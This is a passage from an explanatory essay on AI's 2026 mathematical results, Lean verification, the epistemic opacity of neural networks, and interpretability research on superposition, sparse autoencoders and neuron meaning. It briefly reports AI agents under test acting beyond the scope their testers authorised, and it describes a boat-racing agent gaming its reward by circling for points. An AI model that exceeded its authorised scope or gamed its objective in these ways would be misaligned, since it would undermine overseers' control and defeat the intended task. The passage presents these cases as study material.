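The results of 2026 were harder to check. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points, among a given number in the plane, can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls it the first somewhat famous problem solved by such a model. In July, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, and several independent mathematicians verified the disproof, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old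 Mathematical Idea*.

In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, the problem of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. In this version, an outside force can act on the fluid. Computational Complexity (2026) notes that OpenAI wrote out its results in full in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program called the kernel, which is not a neural network, checks every step of a Lean proof against fixed rules of logic and rejects any step that does not follow.

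OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) released 722 manuscripts at once, though Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors, so the total is not a count of established theorems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through at least one recent machine proof, of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis.

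### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis of 1859 concerns the zeta function. For suitable numbers s, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to other complex numbers. The hypothesis is that all its zeros, apart from a well-understood set, have a real part of exactly one half. If this is true, a standard estimate of how many primes lie below x is never off by much more than the square root of x. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high.

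On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written as a Lean library of about 17 million lines. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.

They first worried about the statement, because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem in the file but not that the theorem is the famous one. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people then compiled the code. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept an invalid proof.

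Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that in his own check all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which rules out a doctored definition. Both used Claude Code, an Anthropic product, to run the checks, but the checking programs produced the verdicts, and anyone can repeat the runs.

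On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions, again with Claude's help. The newsletter writer thezvi reports a reduction from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the 76,000 figure is for the compact version and excludes comments and blank lines, while the other version, meant for easier reading, has about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein found no errors in the compact version.

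The evidence that the theorem is true is thus about as strong as machine checking can make it, but human understanding of the proof is well behind. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that, according to the documentation for the shortened proof, no mathematician has read it through. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. No one has won the $1 million prize for the problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

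"Could not produce" may also be too strong for mathematicians as a group. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival draft of more than 900 pages without AI, which others are still examining. The phrase is more accurate for Alpöge. He admitted in a footnote to his announcement that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his account of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

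None of these results settles the dispute about base models, because they came from systems that combine human text, feedback, long written reasoning and many attempts. Nobody has run the same systems without the feedback to see how the results would change.

### What people still supply

Alpöge contributed mathematical ideas as well as the question. In 1969, Sergei Stepanov had found a new proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a technique from calculus that has no direct counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge used an analogy with a simpler case to steer the work towards a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude then proposed how long the chain should be. In the announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Mint's *Claude solves mathematical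 problem that remained unsolved for 160 years* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse".

People chose the problem and wrote Lean, its rules and Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. In Go, people wrote the rules and decided that winning was the aim. Arguably, this confines such systems to whatever people know how to check. Historical interpretations and city plans have no easy, reliable checker, so they provide no comparable score to learn from. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

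Checking an answer can take far less skill than finding it. In 1903, Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Finding the factors had reportedly taken him three years of Sundays, but a patient schoolchild can check the multiplication. A person who can only multiply could reward a network for correct factors, without specifying how to find them, and end up with a network that factors far better than they do.

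A model can even choose its own problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had a language model set programming tasks for itself and try to solve them, while a computer ran the code to check the answers. The model received no reward for setting a task that it always or never solved, so training favored tasks of useful difficulty. The researchers still wrote that rule and supplied the computer that ran the code.

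The need for a checker therefore limits which subjects this training suits, but does little to limit how far a system can go within them. The limit on subjects may loosen over time, since developers already use language models to grade answers that no program can check, though a grader that makes mistakes will sometimes reward wrong answers.

Even an exact score can reward the wrong thing. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a program that OpenAI had trained on a boat-racing game. Its designers wanted it to win races, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The program learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same three targets repeatedly. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

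Recent language models are also evidence against the view that a machine does only what its makers intend. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing acted outside the scope their testers had authorised, as the evaluation organisation METR described in an August report.

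## What it means to call learned weights opaque

When an AI agent oversteps its instructions, its developers can look up every weight in the network and, if they kept a record of the run, repeat every calculation that led to the act. They may still be unable to explain why the agent did it. People call such a system a black box, even though anyone with the file can read its contents.

### Secrecy, expertise and scale

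In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three situations in which people call a system "opaque". A company may keep its system secret. A system may be public but unreadable to people who have never learned to program. A system may also be hard to follow even for an expert with full access, because it combines a vast number of quantities in ways that do not match human reasoning.

Publishing a system's files ends the secrecy, and teaching people to program helps with the lack of expertise, but neither makes the system smaller. Kimi K3's weights are public, so if an expert who has downloaded them still cannot explain its answers, the cause is not secrecy or ignorance of programming. According to *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, Burrell's paper never defines opacity itself, and the kind of opacity it describes as remaining after full access is a variant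 of an idea from the philosopher Paul Humphreys.

### Opaque to whom, and when

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gave the definition of epistemic opacity that later writers cite most. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The relevant elements are the steps that matter for trusting or explaining the result.

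Greif stresses in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that opacity in this sense is a relation between a process and a knower. The network that learned to add modulo 113 was opaque to everyone until Nanda and colleagues worked out, without changing its weights, that it adds angles.

Humphreys also defined a stronger notion, in which a process is essentially opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements. Greif takes "impossible" to mean that the person has no realistic way around their limits. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion weights for each token, so a person doing one multiplication per second would need about 3,300 years to check one token. If every multiplication is a relevant element, the model is essentially opaque to people.

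But not every multiplication has to be relevant. Someone who wants to know why the modular addition network gives 37 for 100 + 50 needs an explanation in terms of angles, not a list of products. If equally short explanations exist for a language model's answers, people could know all the relevant elements without following every step. Nobody has shown whether such explanations exist for most answers, so it is too early to call language models essentially opaque.

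In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that some opacity in simulation and machine learning does not arise from the knower's lack of skill or limited nature. A lost training record may be one such case. If nobody recorded the order of a network's training examples, even a perfect reasoner might be unable to recover it from the finished weights.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

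In 2020, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three things a person might know about a computation: the algorithm, how the code carries it out, and what happened in a particular run on a particular machine. Calculating a factorial shows the difference between the first two. The factorial of 7 is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 5,040. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* explains that one program can keep a running product, while another sets the 7 aside, works out the factorial of 6, and then multiplies the two. Both give the same answer, so a climate scientist whose model needs factorials has no reason to care which program the model uses.

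The same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input, even when the code has not changed, because the order in which a computer adds numbers can affect the result. Standard computer arithmetic gives 0.6000000000000001 for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3, but 0.6 for 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Chips that add many numbers in parallel may not always add them in the same order.

The code that engineers write for a neural network is fairly short and readable, but it only gives instructions such as "multiply these numbers by those weights and add". The method for recognising a face or continuing a sentence is in the weights. An engineer can therefore understand all of this code and still not know what algorithm the trained network follows.

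The philosopher Florian Boge also distinguishes not knowing how a network works from not knowing what it has learned about the world. In one of his examples, from particle physics, Spencer Chang and colleagues found out what their networks relied on without interpreting the weights. They used networks to tell the simulated traces of a hypothetical particle from ordinary background events, then adjusted the data so that the particle's mass no longer gave any clue. For one version of the particle, the network could no longer tell the two apart, but for another it still did better than guessing until the physicists also removed information about the directions in which the particles flew off.

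### Which properties make a network opaque

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) asks where opacity comes from. He calls a network inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why it generally gives the outputs it does, and training-opaque when they cannot say how the training data led to its weights. He then tests five properties that writers have blamed for opacity. He adds each one to a simple model that everyone can follow and checks whether people can still follow it.

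| Property | An example people can still follow | Makes inference opaque? | Makes training opaque? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size: very many weights | None, according to Søgaard | Yes | No |
| Continuity: quantities that vary smoothly | A rule with cut-offs for height and age | No | No |
| Nonlinearity: more than weighted sums | A rule that picks out red cylinders and blue boxes | No | No |
| Instrumentality: internal quantities with no meaning assigned in advance | Mass used as shorthand for volume times density | No | No |
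| Incrementality: learning from small batches in sequence | A method that ends with the same result in any order | No | Yes, if the order affects the result |

The rule about cylinders and boxes is exclusive-or in another form, so a task that a single-layer perceptron cannot solve can still be easy for a person to understand. Søgaard makes the same point about the curves inside networks. Suppose one step turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leaves it alone. If the result is above 15, a second step multiplies it by 4 and adds 3. With a little patience, anyone can work out that the output is x up to 15, 4x + 3 from there to 30, and 12x + 19 above 30. A reader could not follow thousands of such steps, but Søgaard attributes that difficulty to the number of steps.

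A one-weight model shows why order matters in training. Let y = w·x, with w starting at 0, and train it on two conflicting examples, both with x = 1, whose answers are 2 and 4. With a learning rate of 0.25, each step moves the weight halfway to the current answer. If the 2 comes first, the weight goes to 1 and then to 2.5. If the 4 comes first, it goes to 2 and stays there. To explain the final weight, someone would need to know the order of the examples as well as the examples themselves. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping a full record of training, but repeating a long run step by step would not by itself explain its result.

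Søgaard argues well that curves and smooth quantities are not to blame, but his claim about size is too simple. A network could have a million inputs, each on or off, and a weight of 1 on every connection to its single output. Despite its million weights, one sentence explains everything it does: it counts how many inputs are on. A short program can confirm that all the weights are 1. A large network is hard to understand when its behaviour has no short and accurate description, or when nobody has found one. Size makes this possible, because a network with three weights can always be described briefly.

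Søgaard comes close to this view when he discusses remedies. He compares explaining a network to summarising a book, where a shorter summary is easier to take in but leaves out more. Engineers can sometimes delete 19 out of 20 weights with only a small loss of performance, but in a network with a million weights that still leaves 50,000.

### Why a weight means little by itself

In ordinary software, a programmer can name a quantity "interest_rate" and write a comment about what it does. A weight has only a position and a value, and a reader can't tell from either what the weight does.

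Swapping the two hidden neurons of the exclusive-or network, along with their biases and connections, changes any weight file that lists the neurons in order. The network's output stays the same, because the output neuron adds its inputs and the order of a sum makes no difference. A hidden layer of ten neurons can be arranged in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders, all of which give the same behaviour. Two such layers can be arranged in about 13 trillion ways.

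The values of the weights can also change without affecting the network's output. Many networks use a curve called ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative total and leaves a positive total unchanged. Doubling every weight into such a neuron, along with its bias, doubles its activation, and halving the weights out of it cancels the change. A weight of 0.7 could therefore be 1.4 or 70, as long as the neuron's other weights and its bias are rescaled to match.

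These rearrangements make it hard to compare two networks number by number, but they do not make either one harder to understand, because an explanation of one ordering works for all the others once somebody relabels the neurons. A more serious obstacle is that a single weight or neuron may have no function that a person could name. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the obvious parts of a network often do not match meaningful functions. Many researchers suspect that each feature is spread over many neurons and that features overlap.

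Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the mechanisms by which trained networks work. Williams and colleagues question whether there is one correct way to divide a network into parts for this purpose. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without deciding which is the real level. Similarly, the best division of a network may depend on whether researchers want to control its outputs, predict how it will handle new cases or detect deception. If so, a network could be opaque for one of these purposes but not for another.

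### How hard it is to find a mechanism

In interpretability research, a circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular job. Finding one by simply trying every group of neurons is impractical, because even 50 neurons form about 1.1 quadrillion groups.

Many problems have better methods than trying every possibility, but some questions about networks are provably as hard as famous problems that nobody can solve quickly in every case. One such question is whether a given neuron can ever turn on. Suppose a hidden neuron adds inputs A and B, subtracts C, and adds 0.5. With on/off inputs, it turns on unless A and B are off and C is on, so it checks the condition "A or B or not C". If 100 hidden neurons each check a condition like this, and all connect to an output neuron with weights of 1 and a bias of −99.5, the output neuron turns on only if the inputs meet all 100 conditions at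 once.

Finding out whether any input turns a network's output on means solving the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a problem that no known method always solves quickly. A network with 100 on-or-off inputs has about 10³⁰ input patterns to try. Most computer scientists believe no method will be fast in every case, though nobody has proved it.

In 2024, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of the search for circuits are intractable in simple layered networks under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, and that some remain so even if an approximate answer is enough. They also found more modest searches that a computer can do efficiently. Williams and colleagues list this work among the significant critiques of mechanistic interpretability.

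Such results rule out a method that quickly finds the desired circuit in every possible network, but a method could still work on the networks people train, which are a tiny and unusual selection. Satisfiability is just as hard in the worst case, yet engineers routinely solve large instances of it when checking chip designs, because those instances have structure that a program can exploit. The modular addition network also had such structure. Only work on actual large language models can settle whether they have enough of it.

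Someone could design the network with 100 conditions by hand, choosing every weight for a reason, and still not know whether its output can ever turn on, so the difficulty does not come from learning either.

### Whether an unreadable network has escaped its limits

A network whose weights nobody can read may still be within the limits its makers set, though people sometimes argue otherwise. The most direct counterexample to their argument is SHA-256, a scrambling function that programmers use to check that nobody has altered a file. It turns any text into a string of 256 ones and zeros, and changing one letter of the text changes about half of them. The method is public and people wrote every step, but nobody knows a way to predict the result for a new text except by doing the calculation. The designers intended it to be unpredictable in this way. An earlier case is Turing's program on the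 Manchester computer, whose replies he defied anyone to predict.

Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which Sullivan discusses, is less extreme. Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and used one rule: a coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves, the board separates into clusters. The modeller does not know beforehand where each coin will end up, but after seeing a few runs can expect clusters. Someone may therefore predict a system's general behaviour without being able to foresee its details.

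An untrained network also shows that a network can be unreadable without exceeding its designers' limits. Its weights are random numbers, so they are at least as hard to interpret as trained ones, yet it can do nothing useful.

Opacity matters mainly for two of the five readings of "limit", foresight and intention. The determination reading is about where the behaviour comes from, not whether anyone can trace it. Skill shows in results, so nobody needed to read AlphaGo Zero's weights to see that it played better than its makers. Proofs about architecture hold for every choice of weights, including ones nobody has examined. But makers who cannot read a network lose one way of predicting what it will do and of checking whether it does what they wanted. They have to rely more on testing, which can miss rare situations, as it did with KataGo's handling of ring-shaped groups.

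Being able to understand how a system works would not keep it within its makers' intentions. The boat that circled the lagoon for points was easy to explain once people had watched it, but its behaviour was still unwelcome. Opacity can hide a departure from the makers' intentions, but it is not evidence that one has happened.

### What opacity costs in science

Sullivan argues that an opaque model can still help people understand the world if good evidence connects it to what it models. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and supports her case by comparing three deep networks she considers equally opaque.

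One network detects melanoma from photographs of skin. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the link between the network and the disease is strong, and the network can help explain why a mole needs a biopsy. Another network, Deep Patient, was trained on the records of over 700,000 patients and predicts 78 medical problems. Its link to disease is weaker because nobody knows why some of the patterns in the records go with disease. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for it at routine check-ups, which suggests that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.

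The third network predicted from dating-site photographs whether people identified as gay or straight. Its makers presented it as support for a theory about hormones before birth. Sullivan finds almost no link between the network and that theory, since grooming and photographic habits could account for much of the network's success.

The comparison shows that something besides opacity affects how much people can learn from a model. But opacity can still limit what they learn, by making the link harder to establish. Sullivan mentions image classifiers that separated wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. To rule out such shortcuts, researchers need at least a rough idea of what a network responds to. She accepts this, and thinks that indirect methods, such as maps of the image areas that most affect the output, can often give them a good enough idea. Søgaard is more doubtful and cites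 research that found existing maps of this kind unreliable.

The philosopher Eamon Duede defends opaque models by separating discovery from justification. Researchers who use a network to find a promising idea, and then test the idea by other means, do not need to justify anything the network did. In a case from 2021, mathematicians trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots, called the signature, from geometric measurements. The network was right about 78% of the time, which suggested that the signature and the geometry were connected. The mathematicians then checked which inputs affected its predictions most, which narrowed the search to three quantities. They made a conjecture, found exceptions, revised it and proved the result, and the proof is valid regardless of how they found the idea.

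Duede's other case concerns aftershocks. A network trained on past earthquakes scored 0.85 at predicting where aftershocks would occur, compared with 0.58 for the best existing theory, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its predictions led geophysicists to three measures of stress that the theory had neglected. But in 2019, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score with a model that had only two adjustable numbers. Their work showed that the opacity was avoidable in this case.

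Duede's defence does not extend to uses where the output is the conclusion rather than a starting point for research, as when a network recommends surgery for a patient. Creel argues that scientists, programmers and the public all need transparency, partly to explain results and partly to detect errors introduced by the system itself. A good test record is also a reason to trust a network, but only on cases like those in the test. When a patient is unusual, the doctor needs to know whether the difference affects the network's output, and cannot learn this from its average accuracy.

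A justification doesn't always require someone to follow the reasoning. A mathematician can have good reason to accept a long Lean proof without reading it through, because a checker that people understand has verified every step. Medicine has no such checker, so doctors have more use for an explanation.

### People are opaque too

Søgaard asks what neural networks are opaque compared with, since they often replace people. He imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. She diagnoses it in Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, and he suspects she paid more attention to them than to his symptoms. Mary herself may not know whether he is right. Psychologists have found that people's reports of their own reasons can be unreliable, and a brain scan would not settle the question.

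A network's calculations are at least available. Developers can also keep a complete record of its training, whereas the experiences that shaped Mary's judgement are mostly lost. Søgaard concludes that networks are clearly more transparent than people, even if people may be preferable for other reasons, such as their legal status or more robust performance.

That is true of access, but access is only part of what makes people easier to deal with. Patients know a lot about how doctors tend to go wrong because doctors are people like themselves, and they lack that experience with networks. Mary's mistakes are also partly her own. A second doctor with different patients would probably not share her idea about eyebrows, but a second copy of the same network would repeat the first copy's errors exactly. A health service that replaces many doctors with one network loses the protection of having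 doctors who make different mistakes, even if it can print out the network's calculations.

The comparison still rules out demanding full transparency from a system before anyone relies on it, since no doctor could meet that standard. But investigators can give a network Eric's case twice, once with the eyebrows and once without, and compare the answers. They can't do this with Mary, because she would remember the first visit.

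## How far the weights of trained networks can be read

Researchers can test whether a detail affects a network's output by running the same case twice and changing only that detail. To learn how the network uses the detail, they have to look inside it, and many start with single neurons.

The usual way to work out what a neuron detects is to run the network on many inputs and find the ones that activate the neuron most. If the top hundred images all show dogs, "dog detector" is a reasonable first guess. Many neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network Google built in 2014, fit a simple label like this, but neuron 4e:55 did not seem to. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues reported that it responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

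Polysemantic neurons make the weights attached to them harder to interpret. A strong connection from 4e:55 to a later neuron could mean that the later neuron detects cats or that it detects cars, and a high activation in 4e:55 doesn't show which is in the picture.

### Five features in two neurons

For several years the leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks that do this.

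Suppose a network has two neurons and must represent five features. The activations of the two neurons are the coordinates of a point in a plane. Each feature gets an arrow of length 1, and the arrows are 72 degrees apart, so their tips form a regular pentagon. Feature 1 is the arrow (1, 0), feature 2 is (0.31, 0.95), and so on around the circle. When a feature is present, the network adds its arrow to the activations.

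To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in that feature's arrow and adds the products. For two arrows of length 1, this gives the cosine of the angle between them, which measures their overlap:

cos 0° = 1, cos 72° ≈ 0.31, cos 144° ≈ −0.81

If only feature 1 is present, the readings for the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Features 2 and 5 falsely appear faintly present. Adding a bias of −0.31 and then applying a ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero, leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the rest. Larger weights can scale the 0.69 back up to 1, so two neurons have stored five features without error.

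The scheme fails when features 1 and 3 are present together. Their arrows largely cancel, so both readings drop to 0.19, and the bias removes them. Feature 2 lies between them and gets 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, which stays above zero after the bias is applied. The network therefore detects only feature 2, which was absent. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example of the same confusion, in which "dog" and "heart" together look like "apple".

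Superposition is therefore useful only if features rarely occur together. If each of the five is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about one input in a thousand, compared with 81% of inputs if each is present half the time. Larger networks have room for more features, because two random directions in a space of 1,000 neurons typically overlap by only about 0.03.

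In the pentagon, the first neuron's activation is 1 for feature 1 and 0.31 for features 2 and 5, so someone who looked at its top inputs would call it polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons store only two features, along the arrows (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons take part in both features, but the arrows are at right angles, so their overlap is zero and there is no superposition. A polysemantic neuron is therefore only indirect evidence of superposition.

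### Untangling features with a second network

If features overlap, one remedy is to train another network to pull them apart. A sparse autoencoder takes in a network's activations, re-expresses them as a few active features from a large dictionary, and rebuilds the original activations from those features. Its training objective is to push down

(a₁ − â₁)² + (a₂ − â₂)² + … + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Here the a's are the activations, the â's are the rebuilt versions, the f's are the non-negative strengths of the features, and λ is a number the researchers choose. The first part rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few features. For example, if the activations are (1, 0), a dictionary with the five pentagon arrows can rebuild them from feature 1 at a strength of 1, or from features 2 and 5 at 1.62 each. Both are exact, but the strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 3.24 in the second,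 so the penalty favours the first, which is the right answer.

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic applied this method to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. Human raters gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). The dictionary features scored far better, and one of them seemed to represent God. The following year, the company extracted millions of features from a commercial model. Turning up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model mention the bridge in unrelated replies.

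Enthusiasm then faded. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams got different dictionaries from the same model, and features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. A feature for God might respond to any faintly religious text, or to text with no apparent connection to religion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists further failures, including duplicate features and features that never turn on.

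Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an influential negative result on sparse autoencoders in March 2025. The team tested ways to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training examples. Classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features did worse than an ordinary probe, a small classifier trained directly on the network's activations. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

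The comparison favoured the probe in one respect, since the researchers had chosen in advance what it should detect. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary might still reveal features that nobody had thought of. But the result was evidence against the hope that sparse autoencoders had found the units in which the model works. If they had, a classifier using those units should have performed well on unfamiliar requests.

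### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that the field had misread its evidence. He had looked again at the images for neuron 4e:55 and wondered for a few seconds what they had in common. He concluded (as quoted by thezvi) that "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron."

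A cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both have this V-shaped outline. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. We would not expect a detector of cats and cars to respond to a pool table, so this supports the V shape. Head Topics also reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V in common. The revision is a concession, because it leaves open how strongly the neuron responds to a V that belongs to neither.

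*Zoom In* gave a second piece of evidence, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah thought the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. One of the two now writes that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

His alternative to superposition is what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron picks up related patterns as training goes on. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was small, but someone who saw only the finished neuron would find an odd mixture.

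If a network has too few neurons, the superposition explanation implies that single neurons will respond to unrelated things, whereas the generalisation explanation implies that they will cover broader categories, such as all cars instead of one type of car. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories. He also says that improving the architecture, without changing the size or training data, raised the share of interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99–100%.

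For that network, this is a good argument that crowding was not the main problem. The argument is weaker for language models, which have to deal with far more subjects than an image classifier does. Some overlap is also unavoidable in them. Each layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons that add their results to a shared list of 4,096 numbers, and no more than 4,096 directions in such a list can all be at right angles. Neurons that do the same job may account for part of the overlap, but even a layer with perfectly clean neurons could produce overlapping results.

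### What the 90% counts

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have a single main job, counting those that also have minor offshoots. He thinks another 7% or so combine two related jobs and about 2–4% remain unexplained.

A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's range. Neurons in many recent language models multiply two totals. The first, called the gate, goes through a curve that flattens negative values to nearly zero, while the second can be positive or negative. With a gate of 3, the activation is about 5.7 if the second total is 2 and about −5.7 if it is −2. A strongly negative activation can therefore be as important as a strongly positive one, and may have a different trigger. Counting poles instead of neurons is reasonable but lenient, because a neuron with a different job at each end counts as two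 clean poles rather than one neuron with two jobs.

The figure also depends on which activations the researchers ignore as too weak. Cammarata's neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose such a neuron has a maximum activation of 10 and exceeds 8 on 100 words about the *Titanic*, but lies between 2 and 4 on 900 words about steam engines. Keeping only activations above half the maximum leaves just the words about the *Titanic*, while keeping the top 1,000 words gives a set that is 90% about steam engines. Cammarata leans towards setting the cutoff by the neuron's own range of activations rather than by a fixed percentile. He says that the figure varies with this choice and with what counts as "one thing", and that he gave a number mainly because early readers wanted one. For strong activations, in small samples, he puts the share of neurons that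 are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%.

News reports compared the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from 2023. That year, Steven Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL, then predict each neuron's activations from its explanation alone. The predictions matched the real activations fairly well for 1.7% of the neurons, by the most generous of the team's measures.

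| Share | Model | Unit | What qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | All neurons | An automatic explanation that predicted activations well |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | 500 neurons chosen at random | One main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Poles | One main job, with related offshoots allowed |

The middle row, from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, is the most useful of the three because it compares results on the same model. Chance in choosing the 500 neurons could shift the figure by about four percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the rise from 1.7%. But the test changed along with the tools. A neuron whose explanation captures its main meaning but predicts its activations poorly would fail the 2023 test and pass the 2026 one. It is therefore unknown how much of the rise comes from better tools.

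### Whether the neurons are clean or the definition is loose

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that the essay may go down as a major moment in scientific history, while thezvi called it a solid contribution that was overstated in places.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

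The "iy" neuron illustrates their disagreement. Cammarata cares mostly about why things share a neuron, and in this case the history of training gives a reason. Nanda's objection is about what someone can conclude from the neuron afterwards. A high activation could mean "iy" or "do it yourself", and knowing how the two came to share a neuron doesn't show which one is in the text. Cammarata and Nanda can both be right, but only Nanda's point affects how far someone can rely on the neuron's label.

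A loose definition also makes it easy to find a common thread after the fact. Cammarata describes a neuron that mostly responded to "pr" but also to strings of apparent gibberish in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, he found that they contained "pr" words. This case is convincing because the link is exact and he could have failed to find it. "Things that are vaguely V-shaped" is a looser description, so more things can be made to fit it. One safeguard is to check whether themes are clearer in neurons than in arbitrary mixtures of neurons, where a determined person could also find them.

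de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran a test of this sort on 12 language models. They recorded each unit's activation on 627 sentences, matched it with the most similar unit in another model, and measured how well the pair agreed on sentences they had held back. Then they rotated one model's activations at random. This replaces every unit with a mixture of units but keeps all the distances between sentences the same. If single units meant nothing special, the rotation would make no difference.

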